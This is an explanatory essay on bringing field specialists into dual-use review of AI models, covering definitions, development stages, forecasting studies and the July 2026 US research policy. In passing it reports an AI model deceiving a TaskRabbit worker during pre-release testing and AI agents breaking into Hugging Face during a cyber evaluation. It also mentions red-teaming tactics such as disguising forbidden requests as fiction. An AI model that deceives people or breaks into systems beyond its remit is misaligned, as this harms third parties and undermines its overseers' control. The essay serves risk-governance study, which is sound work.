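# Field specialists in AI model development: proposals for dual-use review and how it is organised

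## What dual use means and who counts as a dual-use expert

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns from a very large body of text, code and images and can then answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields. Its developer, the organisation that trains it, may have few staff who know those fields well. Dual-use review brings in specialists from those fields to judge whether the model has gained abilities that someone could turn to serious harm, and to advise the developer what to do about them. Most of the vocabulary comes from biology, but the concern extends to other fields. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), an article on research oversight, listed encryption and cryptography as possible sources of dual-use findings, along with psychological research that could help someone develop mind-control techniques.

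### Two senses of dual use

"Dual use" has two meanings, and both appear in the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a study of how the United States might keep weapon makers from using biological research. In arms control, the council wrote, the term refers to civilian technologies that also have military uses. Export law uses the term in this sense. European Union rules, for example, apply it to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications.

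The other sense contrasts benefit with serious harm, whoever causes the harm. The council's example was biotechnology, which doctors use to treat disease and terrorists could use to spread it. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) credited the council with introducing the term "dual use dilemma" for beneficial life-science research that could be misused in this way. The two senses often overlap, since both armies and terrorists can use a pathogen. They differ in cases like a model that writes persuasive letters, which charities can use to raise money and swindlers can use to rob pensioners, without any military involvement. The benefit-and-harm sense is the useful one for psychology and economics.

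Later writers usually take their definition from the council's 2004 study, known as the Fink report. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) give it roughly as research that, on present knowledge, could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly divert, or that could threaten public health, agriculture, wildlife, the environment or national security. Holtcamp, paraphrasing the same source, requires "substantial damage" and adds the economy to the list of things at risk, which matters to anyone who wants economists among the reviewers.

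Sources differ slightly on where the wording came from. Grinbaum and Adomaitis say that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, adopted the Fink definition in 2007. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* attributes a very similar text to the board itself. That version defines "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) as life-science work that people could *directly* misapply to pose a significant threat with *broad* consequences, and the two italicized words largely determine which work qualifies.

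### Why the possibility of misuse is too wide a test

A useful test for dual use has to pick out cases in which the maker ought to do something. If dual use meant only that a thing can serve good or bad purposes, nearly everything would qualify. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of a kitchen knife. Every household needs one, and kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet few people would hold the manufacturer responsible for a stabbing.

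One proposed threshold for dual use is a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. The example given is biological warfare. Before the First World War, attackers poisoned wells or handed out infected blankets, with local effects. The later study of anthrax, typhoid and botulinum toxin as weapons made harm possible on a much larger scale.

Directness is about how much work remains between a finding and the harm. The US government's 2024 policy on DURC spelled this out as misuse "with no, or only minor, modification". Two cases from Holtcamp's article mark the ends of the range. In 1943 the botany student Arthur Galston published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner, and military researchers later drew on it to develop the defoliant Agent Orange. Holtcamp doubts that a reviewer would have flagged the thesis, because Galston did not discuss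 military tactics. In 2005, by contrast, two researchers who wanted to protect the US milk supply calculated that a few grams of botulinum toxin at a single dairy plant could kill 400,000 people. Their paper put the target, the agent and the likely toll side by side, and the US health department asked the journal not to print it. (The journal did.)

A directness test would therefore have missed Agent Orange. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Sam Weiss Evans uses misses of this kind to argue that oversight built around known pathogens and direct misapplication focuses on areas where officials already expect trouble, while new threats arise where nobody is looking. His main example is a drug-discovery company whose staff had never considered misuse until a security conference invited them to speak on it. They switched their software from avoiding toxic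 molecules to seeking them, and in under six hours it produced 40,000 probably lethal candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

Evans makes a strong case about where people should look, but it is weaker as a rule for what they should restrict, because a reviewer who treats all research as dual use still has to decide which findings deserve action. The two positions are compatible if reviewers search widely and use scale and directness to decide when to step in.

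Researchers also disagree about whether careless use counts as dual use. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), which covers language technology, limits dual use to malicious reuse of work that was meant to be harmless. It leaves out unintended side effects such as gender bias in machine translation. Grinbaum and Adomaitis include negligent use. The narrower definition gives dual-use experts a clearer job description, but the broader one makes more sense in finance, where a reckless trader can do as much damage as a dishonest one.

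AI models pose a difficulty that research papers pose to a lesser degree. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same request to a model can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A system that judges a request only by its wording will refuse some legitimate users and help some malicious ones. So besides sorting a model's answers into safe and dangerous, someone has to know who asks such questions in real life and what they do with the answers.

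### Two kinds of knowledge

A dual-use expert is a specialist who knows both a field and how its knowledge can be misused. Knowledge of the field lets the specialist tell whether a model's answer is correct, new or difficult. Knowledge of misuse covers how people have done harm with the field's methods, where they usually fail, what they can already find without help, and which defences stand in their way. Life-science regulators already look for both kinds of knowledge in reviewers. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls for reviewers with subject expertise and enough knowledge to review potentially dangerous work. It replaced the 2024 policy, according to ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness.

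People with the first kind of knowledge do not necessarily have the second. Holtcamp quotes the bioethicist Michael Selgelid, who warned that scientists generally lack training in security studies and so may misjudge the risk of publishing. Holtcamp gives the example of a paper on a mousepox strain that killed mice normally resistant to the virus. Someone might apply the same technique to smallpox, but neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to classified information on smallpox proliferation that would have helped them judge the danger. The gap is also partly historical. The National Research Council observed that few American biologists knew much about their country's past weapons programmes, which ended in 1969, whereas many physicists had worked on government weapons research since the Second World War.

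So an ordinary subject expert has only part of what the job requires. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology and received 48 complete responses. Of the respondents, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The sample is small and mostly from Europe and North America, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but it is believable that more researchers consider dual use important than regularly think about it.

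In interviews for *Virologist Opinions* (2025), a study of AI and sensitive biology, virologists had trouble seeing why anyone would use AI in a plan to misuse biology. They said that biology already offers deadly options and is unpredictable enough that an attacker might prefer another method. This could be a blind spot or a sound judgement about attackers. Deciding which requires knowledge of how attackers choose their methods, which a career in virology does not by itself provide.

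Three other roles are easy to confuse with the dual-use expert's. Developers pay people, sometimes with advanced degrees, to write and grade examples from which a model learns. A chemist in that job makes the model better at chemistry, but the job doesn't require her to consider how a poisoner could use the improvement. A general AI safety evaluator knows how to phrase prompts, measure success and notice when a model performs below its ability, but may be unable to tell whether a fluent answer about a cipher is a real attack or nonsense. An ethicist asks what people owe one another and whether a study treats its participants fairly. Kaffee and colleagues found that ethics review in their field concentrates on individual subjects and pays less attention to wider social effects. An ethicist can help decide what to do about a dangerous ability, but will often depend on someone else to recognise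 it.

### Three hard cases

A number theorist who has never studied attacks does not, on her own, qualify as a dual-use expert. She knows the mathematics beneath much of modern encryption and could check a proof that a model produced. Judging whether the result threatens a working system takes other knowledge, because real attackers often bypass the mathematics and exploit careless software. In his 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*, Schneier described the missing element as a habit of asking how things can be made to fail, and thought it far easier to teach someone a subject such as cryptography than to teach that habit. This is a practitioner's opinion with no measurements behind it. If he is right, a developer who hires a brilliant mathematician and plans to add the security mindset later has chosen the harder order.

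A fraud investigator without an economics degree fits the definition better. Years of cases have taught him how swindlers recruit victims, move money and get past a bank's checks, along with the relevant parts of finance. He qualifies as an expert on fraud because the definition requires knowledge but no degree. He would not know enough to assess a model that can find weaknesses in the design of an electricity auction.

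The clinician who treats manipulated patients is the most difficult of the three cases. She understands how coercion works on a person, how long the harm lasts and who is especially vulnerable. But she meets people who sought help after being manipulated, so she seldom sees failed attempts and hears about the manipulator's methods second-hand. Her judgement of how serious a harm would be deserves great weight. To judge whether a model would make a manipulator more successful, she needs either further study of offenders or a colleague who has done it.

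These cases suggest that a person counts as a dual-use expert on a particular question, and that when no single person has the necessary knowledge, a developer can sometimes get it from two people. The number theorist and a specialist in breaking ciphers could together review what neither could review alone, provided they work on the same evidence and talk to each other.

### The stages at which a developer makes decisions

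What a specialist can change depends on the model's stage of development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, development runs from data preparation to monitoring and updates after release, and the steps often overlap. The table lists the main steps in order.

| Stage | What happens | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
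| Choice of data | Staff and data workers collect, clean and filter the raw material | What to leave out, including examples that contain dangerous knowledge |
| First training, or pre-training | The model learns general patterns from the whole collection, using large amounts of computing power | Whether to begin, how large a model to train and on which data |
| Checkpoints | Staff save copies of the unfinished model, which they can test | Whether to continue, change course or stop |
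| Post-training | Further training shapes how the model behaves and what it refuses | Which behaviour to reward and where refusals should begin |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff use the model, often before the public can | Who may use it, with which tools and under what supervision |
| Release | Outsiders gain access through an online service or by downloading the model | Whether to release, to whom and with which safeguards |

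Reviewers have the least evidence to go on when advising on early decisions. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, argue for reviewing some specialised biological models before training starts. This is feasible because the builders of such a model often know what it is for. One example in the paper is designed to predict which viral mutations will escape the immune system. Hanke and colleagues note that abilities in general-purpose AI, by contrast, emerge without anyone intending them. A reviewer at the data stage can therefore recommend leaving material out, but has to guess what the finished model will be able to do. Once there is a checkpoint, the reviewer can test it. Release can be irreversible, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

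Red-teaming means deliberately trying to bring out harmful abilities or behaviour in a model, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as fiction. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model's help than with other available tools. If 20 of 100 beginners complete a task with a search engine and 35 of another 100 complete it with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A red team may extract an alarming answer that gives no uplift because the same instructions are easy to find in a library.

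An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. RAND, an American research organisation, describes an example in its working paper *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). Al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme in 2001 after reading Western biomedical publications, though the planned attack never happened. Reviewers of AI models also create information hazards. A developer needs a careful account of how a model helped a tester break a cipher or deceive a victim in order to repair the model, but that account would be nearly as useful to an attacker.

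## The case for consulting field specialists before a model is finished

The proposal that developers consult field specialists while building a model has no agreed founding text. It grew out of requests made between 2018 and 2026 by researchers and companies, most of whom asked for less than a full review during training.

### What the proposals ask for

Brundage, Avin and colleagues made an early request for outside expertise in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report that followed a 2017 workshop at Oxford on how people might use AI to do harm. The last of their four recommendations was to widen the range of stakeholders and domain experts "involved in discussions of these challenges". They suggested national security experts, ethicists, businesses and the general public, among others, but did not ask any of them to inspect an unfinished model.

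Two of the other recommendations come closer to that. One is that AI researchers should contact the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. The other is that they should borrow methods from fields with more experience of dual use, as with red-teaming in computer security. Brundage and colleagues also asked whether some AI findings should go through a risk assessment before publication, as is normal in biotechnology, but left the question open.

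By 2023 the proposals were about the models themselves. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguished biological design tools from large language models. Biological design tools learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other agents, and he wanted their developers to carry out dual-use review before, during and after development. For large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, he asked for mandatory evaluation by outsiders before release. His demand for review at every stage therefore does not extend to the models that most people use.

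In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) went further for general-purpose models. They included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and proposed tests at regular intervals during a training run and again before internal deployment. They suggested that in a mature system, a developer might need approval from an outside auditor or regulator to continue a risky run. The paper is mainly about when to test and what to test for, and less about which professions should do the testing.

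The closest match to a request for cryptographers, psychologists and economists is the recruitment notice for OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network*, which opened in 2023. OpenAI invited applications from specialists in psychology, persuasion and economics, as well as chemistry and biology. It did not list cryptography, but it did list steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking material. OpenAI said it might call on members at several stages of a system's deployment, which is a weaker commitment than consulting them during training.

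Later texts treat specialist involvement as good practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, praised one company for working with outside organisations, including SecureBio and RAND, to identify the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. But the company scored only 50% on that item, partly because it had published nothing comparable for other kinds of risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models that anyone can download, recommends that specialists in areas such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure help shape how people understand, evaluate and govern misuse. It cites the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses whether advances in chemistry affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026)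 lists institutional dual-use review among the safeguards for AI systems that carry out research, along with red-teaming before deployment and human approval of high-risk experiments.

The argument behind these requests has four premises:

1. Models gain abilities in fields that their developers do not master.
2. People who know how others misuse a field notice dangers that most evaluators miss.
3. Some choices during training are costly to reverse, and a model can cause harm before release.
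4. The gain from consulting specialists exceeds the cost in time, money and leaked knowledge.

### Abilities that developers do not foresee

Shevlane and colleagues note that a general-purpose model's new abilities are hard to forecast and often surprise its developers. An ability can also go unnoticed for some time after a model is built. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step.

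*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes two further ways a model's abilities can go unnoticed. A company that adapts someone else's model to its own business may give it skills that the original developer didn't anticipate. And a model that post-training has taught to refuse certain requests may still be able to fulfil them, in which case a tester who sees only refusals will wrongly conclude that it can't.

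A developer can be surprised by a model's ability and still have the expertise to understand it. One with a large security team may understand an unexpected hacking ability perfectly well once it appears. The premise that developers lack expertise is more convincing for subjects in which an AI company has little commercial reason to hire specialists, such as the psychology of coercion or the design of electricity markets.

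If almost all research is dual use, as Evans holds, developers seem obliged to consult every field about every model, with no guidance on whom to consult first. Shevlane and colleagues suggest narrowing the search to extreme harm, on the order of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. They would have developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for harm on that scale in the wrong hands. They list nine abilities to look for, including deception, political strategy, and persuasion and manipulation.

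This threshold makes the task manageable, but it fits some fields better than others. A pathogen can cause enough harm in a single event to pass it. Fraud and psychological manipulation usually hurt people one at a time, so a model could help ruin thousands of families while causing far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer who wants useful advice from psychologists and economists would have to set a lower threshold for them or count the harm across all of a model's users.

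A list of nine abilities also does not address Evans's worry that reviewers look only where they already expect trouble. Shevlane and colleagues concede that nobody can anticipate every route to extreme harm. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend combining checklists, which stop people forgetting known risks, with experienced specialists who can connect an unfamiliar situation with past incidents. This favours short conversations with specialists in many fields, and a long review only where someone can describe a plausible route to serious harm.

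### What specialists notice

Failed weapons programmes show why knowledge of misuse matters. Sandbrink recounts how Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in the 1990s, also tried to make biological weapons. The attempt failed even though its leader had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink thinks the most likely reason was a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written protocols leave out. State programmes in Iraq and the Soviet Union struggled instead because secrecy made it hard to coordinate large teams and pass knowledge between them.

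A reviewer new to the subject might ask whether the model can name dangerous pathogens, but a specialist who knows the field's history would test whether it can work out why an experiment failed, or take over enough of the work for a small group to manage without a large team.

Specialists can also prevent more ordinary mistakes. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that people with little expertise in a field can make training data unusable or harmful when they label it or merge it from different formats. Their catalogue also describes graders who approve computer code without spotting its security flaws, so that training rewards the model for writing more code like it. A cryptographer might catch a flaw that a general programmer would miss.

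Instead of consulting specialists, developers could rely on general evaluators and automated tests. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, costs little to run once it exists. Company staff also know the model better than an outsider can and have fuller access to it. Even manipulation can be tested with a scored game. Google DeepMind built one called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

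These methods have gaps that specialists can fill. Gipiškis and colleagues note that public benchmarks have to leave out sensitive questions about weapons, which are often the ones that matter most. The questions may also have been in a model's training data, which would inflate its score. Using a second model as the grader is cheap, but it may give higher scores to long answers, or to answers that resemble its own. A high score at "Make-me-say" shows that a model can steer a conversation, but it takes someone who has studied how manipulators work to judge whether the same skill would help it isolate a lonely person from their family.

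Gipiškis and colleagues describe a sensible arrangement in which developers run benchmarks often and bring in human red-teamers when the scores rise, on the condition that benchmark scores correlate with what red-teamers find. Specialists need to check this correlation in each field. If it holds, they can spend far less time on routine testing afterwards.

None of this shows how much more specialists find than competent generalists do. Developers could test this directly by giving both groups the same model and the same number of hours, then having a separate panel judge which reported dangers were real. Until they publish such comparisons, the case for specialists rests on plausible reasoning and examples from weapons history.

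### Choices that are hard to undo

A developer who waits until a model is nearly ready has already made many of the decisions that a specialist might have changed. Training is slow and expensive, so according to Sandbrink the course of the next generation of models is set many months before release. One remedy he suggests is removing certain dual-use scientific documents from the training data, which is much easier before training than after. Once people have downloaded a model, someone can train a copy to do what the original could not.

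Shevlane and colleagues add that tests at the end of development may reveal little about the model as it was before it was trained to refuse in post-training. That earlier version becomes the relevant one if the refusals later fail or if someone steals it. They recommend testing throughout development, beginning with smaller experimental models that may give early warning. A developer who finds something worrying can study it, change the data or method, or train a weaker model than planned.

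A model can also cause harm before the public has access to it. Staff who use an unreleased model to write code may unknowingly accept subtle vulnerabilities from it, so Shevlane and colleagues suggest evaluating models before internal deployment too. Testing carries its own risks. Before GPT-4's wider release, the Alignment Research Center used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs. In August 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation the previous month.

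The drawback of early review is that the model will change afterwards. Some abilities appear only at a larger scale, so a small model's failure is weak evidence about its successor. A developer could reasonably conclude that specialists should save their time for the finished model. The mandatory test before release that Sandbrink prefers would also give companies a reason to reduce dangerous abilities throughout development, because they would know they had to pass it.

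That incentive helps only if the company can tell early on what would make its model fail, and in an unfamiliar field it may need a specialist's help to do so. A test just before launch also comes when delay is most expensive. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers not to promise customers or investors a release date, and to have other projects ready to use the computers if a training run is paused. Companies that ignore this advice will find it hard to act on a late warning. A test before release also can't prevent harm from earlier internal use. The case for early consultation is therefore good when a decision is expensive to reverse or staff are about to start using the model, and weaker when the reviewer would have to guess at abilities that nobody can yet observe.

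### What review costs

Nobody can precisely measure the benefits and drawbacks of consulting specialists early. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged methods of assessing risk from general-purpose AI too immature for good quantitative analysis, and named the choice of whom to involve as an important consideration. Red-teaming takes more money and effort than running a benchmark. It also takes time, which a company racing its competitors has strong reasons to save.

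Leaked knowledge is the less obvious cost. Besides the testers' methods, Shevlane and colleagues identify other things that can escape from a dangerous-capability test:

- The results may reveal that some new kind of attack is possible, and that alone could encourage others to attempt it.
- Another developer can use the test questions as training material for a model with the same dangerous ability.

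- Testers sometimes train a model to be dangerous in order to study it, and someone could steal that model.

The problem is also commercial. A rival company that learns a model scored highly on a dangerous ability may infer that the model is strong in general, and cut its own safety work to catch up.

Developers can reduce these risks by keeping test details private and telling each specialist only what the task requires, but this secrecy also prevents outside scientists from checking the quality of the review. Early consultation is easiest to justify when it is brief and the specialist sees little sensitive material. A long review with full access is harder to justify unless the specialist's judgement adds a good deal to what the developer already knows.

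### How well specialists judge danger

Noticing a danger and estimating its size are different skills. Two studies from the Forecasting Research Institute, which researches how well people predict events, provide some evidence about estimating.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study with 46 specialists who were close to the ideal dual-use expert. Of these, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most of the 46 held doctorates. The study also included 22 generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The researchers asked participants how each of thirteen scenarios in which language models gained particular abilities would change the risk of a disaster.

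The disaster was an epidemic of human origin that would kill 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the same study, the median specialist put the annual chance at 0.3%. The estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Nobody can check these estimates against experience within a useful period, so the study can't show whether the specialists were right.

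The ability in the scenario is easier to check, and it was less remote than the word "hypothetical" suggests. In 2025 a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Outperforming most individuals is easier than matching a top team, but a company that had treated the scenario as a distant problem would have been slow to prepare.

The other study compared forecasts with a measured result. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices to see whether language models from mid-2025 helped them with laboratory work. One group could use the models, and the other had only the internet. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict how many people in each group would succeed at three core tasks. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports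 the outcome.

| Group | Median forecast of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 7% |
| With language models | 27% | 5% |

The median forecasts imply an uplift of about 15 percentage points, but the trial found none, and the group with models did slightly worse than the group without. If the two groups were about equal in size, the group with models had roughly four successes and the other had five. That difference is too small to show that the models hindered people, and the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

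The forecasters' estimate for novices who had only the internet was 5 points too high, so part of their error was underestimating how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. Their estimate for the group with models was 22 points too high. Their main mistake was to assume that an impressive assistant would produce results at the bench. Sandbrink had left this question open in 2023, when he wondered whether instructions in words could replace enough tacit knowledge for people with little laboratory experience.

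The generalists with strong forecasting records came closer to the trial's results than the experts in biosecurity or virology did. After learning the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. These findings count against having a developer ask a virologist how dangerous a model is and treat the answer as a measurement.

The trial's result counts much less against asking virologists what to look for. The trial tested whether people could predict beginners' success, and a specialist may be poor at that and still recognise which answer from a model would remove a real obstacle. The result is also limited to novices and to models that are now more than a year old. A trained biologist with a 2026 model might gain much more, or might not have needed help at all.

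Experts also err in different directions. The virologists in *Virologist Opinions* struggled to see why an attacker would use AI at all, whereas the forecasters expected far too much from it. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on AI and biology that focus on different tools and differ widely in how urgent they make the danger seem. A developer who consults only one specialist may therefore get a confident answer that another would contradict.

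The practical remedy is to ask specialists for testable claims. A virologist might say that a model would help a beginner overcome a particular obstacle, and a controlled trial could then test this with a harmless substitute task. People with good forecasting records could use the result to estimate the wider risk. This takes longer than a single interview, but it relies on specialists for the judgements they are most likely to get right.

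Both studies concern biology, and expert judgement is probably more reliable in fields where experts quickly learn whether they were wrong. A cryptographer who suspects a model has found a weakness in a cipher can often test the attack, whereas an economist who expects a model to destabilise a market may wait months or years for an answer, and so has had fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

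## How research institutions review sensitive work

Research institutions already ask specialists to judge work that could do harm, and they have rules about who advises and what happens to their advice. A developer that wants outside review of its models could borrow from three kinds of committee.

| Committee | What it reviews | When it acts | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-science review committee | Experiments that could make a virus, bacterium or toxin more dangerous | Before funding, and at least once a year afterwards | Which risks and safeguards to report to the funder, who makes the decision |
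| Human-subjects board | Risks to the people who take part in a study | Before the study begins | Whether the study may go ahead |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Risks that AI research poses to society | After a grant programme chooses its projects and before it pays them | What changes to ask for, and whether to recommend funding |

### The H5N1 papers

Life-science review took its present form after arguments about experiments that scientists had already done. Grinbaum and Adomaitis date the current debate to 2005, when a team published its reconstruction of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. In a late revision, the authors added a statement of purpose that gave a better reason for the experiment but did not make it any safer. It named protecting public health as the main aim and also mentioned "historical curiosity".

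A similar argument followed a few years later over H5N1, a bird influenza virus. To find the genetic changes that would let it cause a pandemic, researchers altered the virus until it could spread through the air between mammals. Two papers published in 2012 described the work, which the researchers defended as essential to public health. Critics replied that the researchers had created a high and unprecedented risk to gain knowledge. The dispute led to a moratorium on the research and restrictions on publishing it. The publishing restrictions ended within months, after the researchers revised the original article, but a freeze on federal funding lasted until 2017, when the government issued a new framework.

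By the time people were arguing about publishing the H5N1 papers, the altered virus already existed, and advisers could only say how much of the work to print. Someone who had seen the research plan could have proposed a weaker strain or a different method. A specialist who first tests an AI model in the week before its launch is in a similar position. Judgments about danger can also change quickly. Restrictions on the H5N1 papers were introduced and dropped within months, although the experiment had not changed.

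### From a list of pathogens to a judgement of risk

The US government has issued at least five policies on dual-use research in the life sciences since 2012. The earliest set out federal oversight of dual-use research of concern (DURC), a 2014 policy covered oversight by research institutions, and 2017 guidance dealt with pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A 2024 policy combined these policies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, planned to apply it from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice published that June, dealt with terminating or suspending "dangerous gain-of-function" research under the order. Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent so that it gains a property such as the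 ability to spread more easily or infect new hosts.

Under the replacement US Government policy of July 2026, gain-of-function research counts as dangerous if it could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing at least one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity or a vaccine, helping the agent resist treatment or escape detection, and recreating an extinct agent. Serious harm covers damage to the economy and can include information hazards.

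The main change described in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) is that review now starts from what the research could lead to, rather than from a limited list of regulated pathogens. This partly answers Sam Weiss Evans's complaint that oversight built around known pathogens misses threats from elsewhere. The drawback is that researchers now have to judge a risk instead of quickly checking a list. The government tried to limit disagreement by specifying that an experiment has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if scientists with relevant expertise would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The definition gives no number, so two careful experts could still disagree about an experiment with, say, a 2% chance of a dangerous result.

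Critics object to the rules' vagueness and breadth. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the wording will cause confusion about which studies the government will support. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warns that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer would rather the country spend on safer facilities and training.

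AI developers face the same choice between a specific list and a general instruction. A list of dangerous abilities leaves out the ones nobody thought of, but if a company tells its staff to call a specialist whenever a model "could cause serious harm", each team will interpret the instruction differently.

### The July 2026 policy step by step

The policy applies to researchers and institutions that receive or apply for federal life-science funding. It bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires review of research that might turn out to be dangerous. Suppose a virologist at an American university wants to study how an animal virus responds to an existing drug, and the virus might become resistant to it.

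1. Before applying for money, she decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to her answer in writing. A designated official at the university certifies that the application is truthful.
2. If she thinks the project may qualify, she works with the university's institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five people with life-science expertise and enough knowledge to review such research. Together they write an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
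3. The funding agency checks the attestations on proposals that it may fund. It can flag a project that the researcher and the university did not.
4. If the agency is still interested, the virologist and the IRE prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan has to change the experiment so that it doesn't produce the dangerous result. A plan for producing that result safely is not acceptable.
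5. An independent third-party review body, which serves the whole federal government, studies the documents and sends the agency a recommendation. Its target is 90 days "to the extent practicable", or 30 for an expedited review. Officials can request the faster review when the expected benefits outweigh the risks and the work responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security.
6. The agency decides whether to fund the project.
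7. Once work begins, the IRE checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the research may have become dangerous in the policy's sense, she has to stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

Under these rules, most of the expertise on misuse is in the federal body in Washington. The members of an IRE need life-science expertise, and the government encourages institutions to add people from the local community and the laboratory safety committee. The federal body must also include specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity, law enforcement, national security and ethics, and let intelligence and defence agencies contribute what they know. This could help in a case like the mousepox paper, where neither the authors nor the editors had seen classified information about smallpox. But the federal body routinely sees full assessments only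 for projects that someone has already flagged.

The system depends heavily on the first attestation. A researcher who attests "no" goes through the usual funding process, while one who attests "perhaps" has to write two analyses and a plan and then wait for outside review. To discourage researchers from answering "no" for convenience, the government allows the federal body to audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. A researcher who deliberately makes a false attestation can lose her federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. She can face the same penalty if she fails to recognise and report an unexpected danger.

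The 25% figure is a ceiling, and the body "may" audit, so it could audit none and still comply. Even at the maximum rate, a false attestation would have a one in four chance of being audited in a given year, and the auditor would still have to notice what the researcher left out. Auditing a quarter of NIH's negative attestations could also be a lot of work, since its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes the agency as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. An AI company that asked each team to declare whether its model needed a specialist would also risk false declarations, because a team that answered "no" would usually finish sooner.

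The deadlines below for putting these rules into practice count from 20 July 2026, the date on the policy. The government released the policy eight days later.

| Deadline | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (18 October 2026) | Funding agencies | Set up the independent review body |
| 120 days (17 November 2026) | Funding agencies | Give institutions guidance on carrying out the policy |
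| 180 days (16 January 2027) | Research institutions | Set up an IRE, name a responsible official and train researchers |

By December 2026, the agencies' deadlines had passed and the institutions had a few weeks left before theirs. It is less clear how much of the system was working. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a web page for researchers, still listed potentially dangerous research as paused. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing updated on 16 November, describes the policy but does not mention a working review body or published guidance.

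Under NIH's July 2026 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the suspension ends only when the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists, so researchers have to wait if reviewers are late. At an AI company, training usually continues unless somebody has agreed in advance that it will stop. A company that adopts specialist review has to choose whether training stops or continues when the specialist is late, and that choice may matter more than the length of the deadline.

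### Work done only on a computer

The July 2026 policy covers proposals to create or modify a dangerous biological agent in the laboratory, even if the idea came from a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational (*in silico*) research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the project involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The White House science office will convene a group whose only required task is to follow developments where AI and biology meet.

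The prohibition does not cover a company that trains a language model on virology papers. If a federally funded biologist later uses the model to design an altered virus and proposes to make it, her institutional review entity (IRE) has to consider the plan. The prohibition also would not cover the drug-discovery company whose software proposed the nerve agent VX, because the company worked on a computer and because VX is a synthetic chemical with no biological source.

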